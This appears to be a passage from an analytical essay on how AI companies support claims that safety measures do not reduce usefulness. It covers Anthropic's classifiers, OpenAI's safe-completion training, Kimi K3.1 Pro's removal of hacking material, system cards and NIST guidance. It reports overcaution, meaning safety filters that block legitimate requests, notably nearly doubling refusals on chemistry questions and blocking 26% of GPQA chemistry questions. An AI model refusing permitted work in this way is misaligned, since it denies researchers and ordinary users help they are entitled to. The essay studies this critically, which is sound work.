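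Sharma and colleagues describe adding the filters to existing answers in a separate chemistry test, but do not describe doing so for the 5,000 conversations. If Claude answered each conversation twice, some refusals would have appeared in only one of the two answers by chance, and the interval would be wider than in the last row.

At best, the data rule out an increase of 0.6 points or more. That would support a claim with a 1-point margin, but not with the half-point margin suggested earlier for over-refusal. Anthropic set a similar limit. When Sharma and colleagues tuned the filters on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they allowed refusals on conversations with several turns to rise by at most 0.5 points. They used this limit to choose settings, not as a margin for the final test, but companies rarely publish any such limit. Confirming with 90% power that Claude.ai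 meets it would take about 28,000 conversations if the true increase is 0.38 points.

The effect on people who ask about chemistry is also much larger than the average. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the filters blocked another 3.4%, which nearly doubled the refusals. The interval for that increase runs from about 2.4 to 4.7 points, so the filters would fail even with a 2-point margin. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the filters wrongly blocked 26%. Sharma and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and acknowledge in the main text that the increase is more noticeable for chemistry.

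The 0.38-point increase also applies to only one version of the system. The paper's largest safety test used an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version, whose rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. No tested version had both the prototype's safety results and the 0.38-point increase.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

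A year later, Anthropic had a replacement that needed less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment, in which the new filter processed live traffic without acting on its results. It flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this rate was 87% lower than the original system's.

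The 0.05% rate was published without a sample size or an interval. It is still good evidence about how much the new filter adds to Claude's own refusals, because a filter that flags 0.05% of queries can't add more than 0.05 percentage points to the refusal rate. Sampling error would hardly matter, since even if the month's traffic had been only 2,000 queries with one flag, the upper limit would be 0.28%, well within a half-point margin.

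The 87% drop is much weaker evidence, because it compares different filters on different models about a year apart. It also compares different measures. The 0.38 points were an increase over the unguarded model's refusals, while the 0.05% includes every flag, including any on requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

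Anthropic's description of the original figure changed too. In 2025, Anthropic described the increase of 0.38 points as small and not significant. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the old system's refusal rate and computing cost had "limited the deployment viability", and the new announcement mentioned users' frustration. The later description is more useful because it treats the increase as a real drawback. A margin set in 2025 would have shown whether the increase was acceptable.

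### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI made a more ambitious claim for the training method it used in GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that the method improves safety on ambiguous requests and "substantially increases model helpfulness". It trains models to give as much help as the safety rules allow instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

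If a company shows an improvement on both endpoints, it doesn't need a margin for either. It still needs a fair baseline. Yuan and colleagues built one by training two models meant to differ only in the kind of safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's older o3 model, but those two differ in many other ways.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt from each model. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then rated only the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The two models' helpfulness averages therefore cover different sets of answers, which is the same problem that dropping refusals causes. In one of the paper's examples, o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance, while GPT-5 offered only general guidance. If the judge calls o3's answer unsafe, one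 of o3's most detailed answers is left out of its helpfulness average, while GPT-5's answer still counts.

The rating scale favours the new method too. A bare refusal scores 1, and a refusal with safety advice scores 2 even if it gives no direct help with the task. On clearly malicious prompts, the new method raised helpfulness by more than a point, and some of that gain may come from politer and more informative refusals. Those could be a real improvement, but most people wouldn't say they make a model more useful. On harmless and ambiguous prompts, the gains were small but significant.

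Human reviewers provide better evidence. They compared the two specially trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. These comparisons included unsafe answers, so they avoid the selection problem in the automated test.

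The average rating rose by 0.06 on the reviewers' safety scale of 0 to 3, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.08 based on the published standard errors. Three to five people rated each comparison, and their ratings may not be independent. Even if five ratings counted as only one, the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.11, so this test would still show a safety gain.

For requests with openly malicious intent, Yuan and colleagues claim only "comparable safety", which is a non-inferiority claim without a stated margin. A footnote mentions a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though they argue that the additional failures were probably less serious. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, they report that the new method "matches" the old one on safety. If the safety verdicts for the two models differed on 10% of those prompts, the confidence interval would extend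 about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. Whether that is precise enough depends on how many more dangerous answers about biology OpenAI would accept.

All of these prompts concern sensitive subjects, so the results support a claim about helpfulness on those subjects. They don't show whether the training affected the model's performance in mathematics or programming.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

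The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to let anyone download the model's weights, which would allow users to remove filters, so it removed cyberattack material from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

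The new model scored 9.5 points lower than the version that scored 90.5%, and 48 points higher than Kimi K3. The first comparison is the right way to measure the effect of removing the material. The second is the right way to tell whether the new model makes hacking easier than the old one did, and it shows that the new model is far more capable of causing harm.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding, 3D modeling, and financial research". Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the post as mostly a list of benchmark gains and adds that the model was trained with much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3. The gains are relative to Kimi K3, so improvements from the extra training could hide a loss from removing the hacking material.

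A claim that the removal left other abilities intact would require testing the models with and without the material on the same coding tasks. Security work needs its own test, because people who defend systems also write exploits to find weaknesses. For them, part of the 9.5-point reduction is a loss of usefulness.

Outsiders can test a downloadable model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Kimi K3, and NIST published the success rates on an exploit-writing benchmark with 95% confidence intervals. But the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't the version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison that matters most for the joint claim.

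### What system cards report

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, a long document describing its safety tests. Most readers will see only the summary. These are comparisons from OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra and from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5:

| New model | Compared with | Safety | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" | Better, as part of a "Pareto improvement" |
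| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | "mixed" | Rare |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | "performs comparably" | "among the lowest" of recent models |

None of these statements comes with an interval, a margin or a sample size. The full cards have more detail, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether "comparably" means within half a point or within five. "Significantly" could refer to a statistical test or just mean "much". "Among the lowest" depends on which other models Anthropic included, and a model could fit that description while refusing more harmless requests than its predecessor.

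OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement, meaning that safety or usefulness got better and neither got worse. To support this joint claim statistically, OpenAI would need to show superiority on both, because no test can show that a loss is exactly zero.

Some differences are large enough to be clear without a formal test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with only 100 independent requests per model, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about 21 to 44 percentage points. But the gain does not show how often Astra refuses legitimate security work.

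Anthropic is more candid in its summary for Mythos 5.1. It reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", so it does not claim that the model is both safer and no less useful. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the useful caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

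### Claims that leave out the affected users

Claude Fable 5 has filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic says that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Claude Mythos 5.

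This comparison leaves out the sessions that the filters changed, so it can't show how much the filters reduce usefulness. Suppose the switch happens in 5% of sessions and Opus 4.8's success rate in them is 10 percentage points lower. The success rate over all sessions then falls by half a point. If Opus 4.8's success rate is 40 points lower, the overall rate falls by 2 points. Biologists and security researchers would probably lose more than the average user, because their prompts are more likely to trigger the filters.

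The switch also complicates outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8. Programs that connected to the model directly got a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, unless the evaluator turned on a fallback.

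A test should include the substitute answers if the claim is about what users get, but not if it is about what Fable 5 can do by itself.

### Official guidance

The US government has begun to write guidance on tests like these. CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests of language models, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft of preliminary practices, which companies may follow voluntarily. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. (A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the mixed models described earlier.)

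Under the draft's first two practices, evaluators define clear objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. For a joint claim, that would mean deciding what "useful" covers before choosing the tests. The draft focuses on capabilities, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton urge NIST to widen the scope, because accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective.

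In July, an international network of government AI institutes published best practices that leave out refusal testing and the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). They can help a company run a benchmark properly, but not decide whether a rise in refusals is small enough to call a model "no less useful".

### Live traffic and outside checks

Live traffic solves two problems that limit academic tests, because it consists of real user requests and there is a lot of it. With a million conversations instead of 5,000, the interval around an increase of 0.38 points would run from about 0.37 to 0.39. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned advanced chemistry, the sample would contain 1,000 such conversations, enough to reveal a large increase in refusals.

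A company can also randomly assign users to the old or the new version, as Spotify does with product changes. It could then see whether users who are refused rephrase the question, give up or stop using the product. A shadow deployment can't measure this, because users never see the filter's decision.

Real conversations don't come with correct answers, so a company can count refusals in a million of them far more easily than it can count mistakes. It still needs benchmarks or human ratings to show that answers haven't become worse. In a sample that large, how the company defines a refusal and whether it compares the models on the same traffic in the same month can easily matter more than sampling error.

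Outsiders usually can't check those choices, because companies have good reasons to keep users' conversations private. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company ran ten comparisons and published the best one. They may be able to test the released model, but often not the version without the safety measure, which they need as a baseline.

Companies could publish more without exposing anyone's conversations. For the 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they could report how many only the filtered version refused and how many only the unfiltered version refused. Those two counts would be enough for anyone to calculate the paired interval and compare it with a margin they choose.
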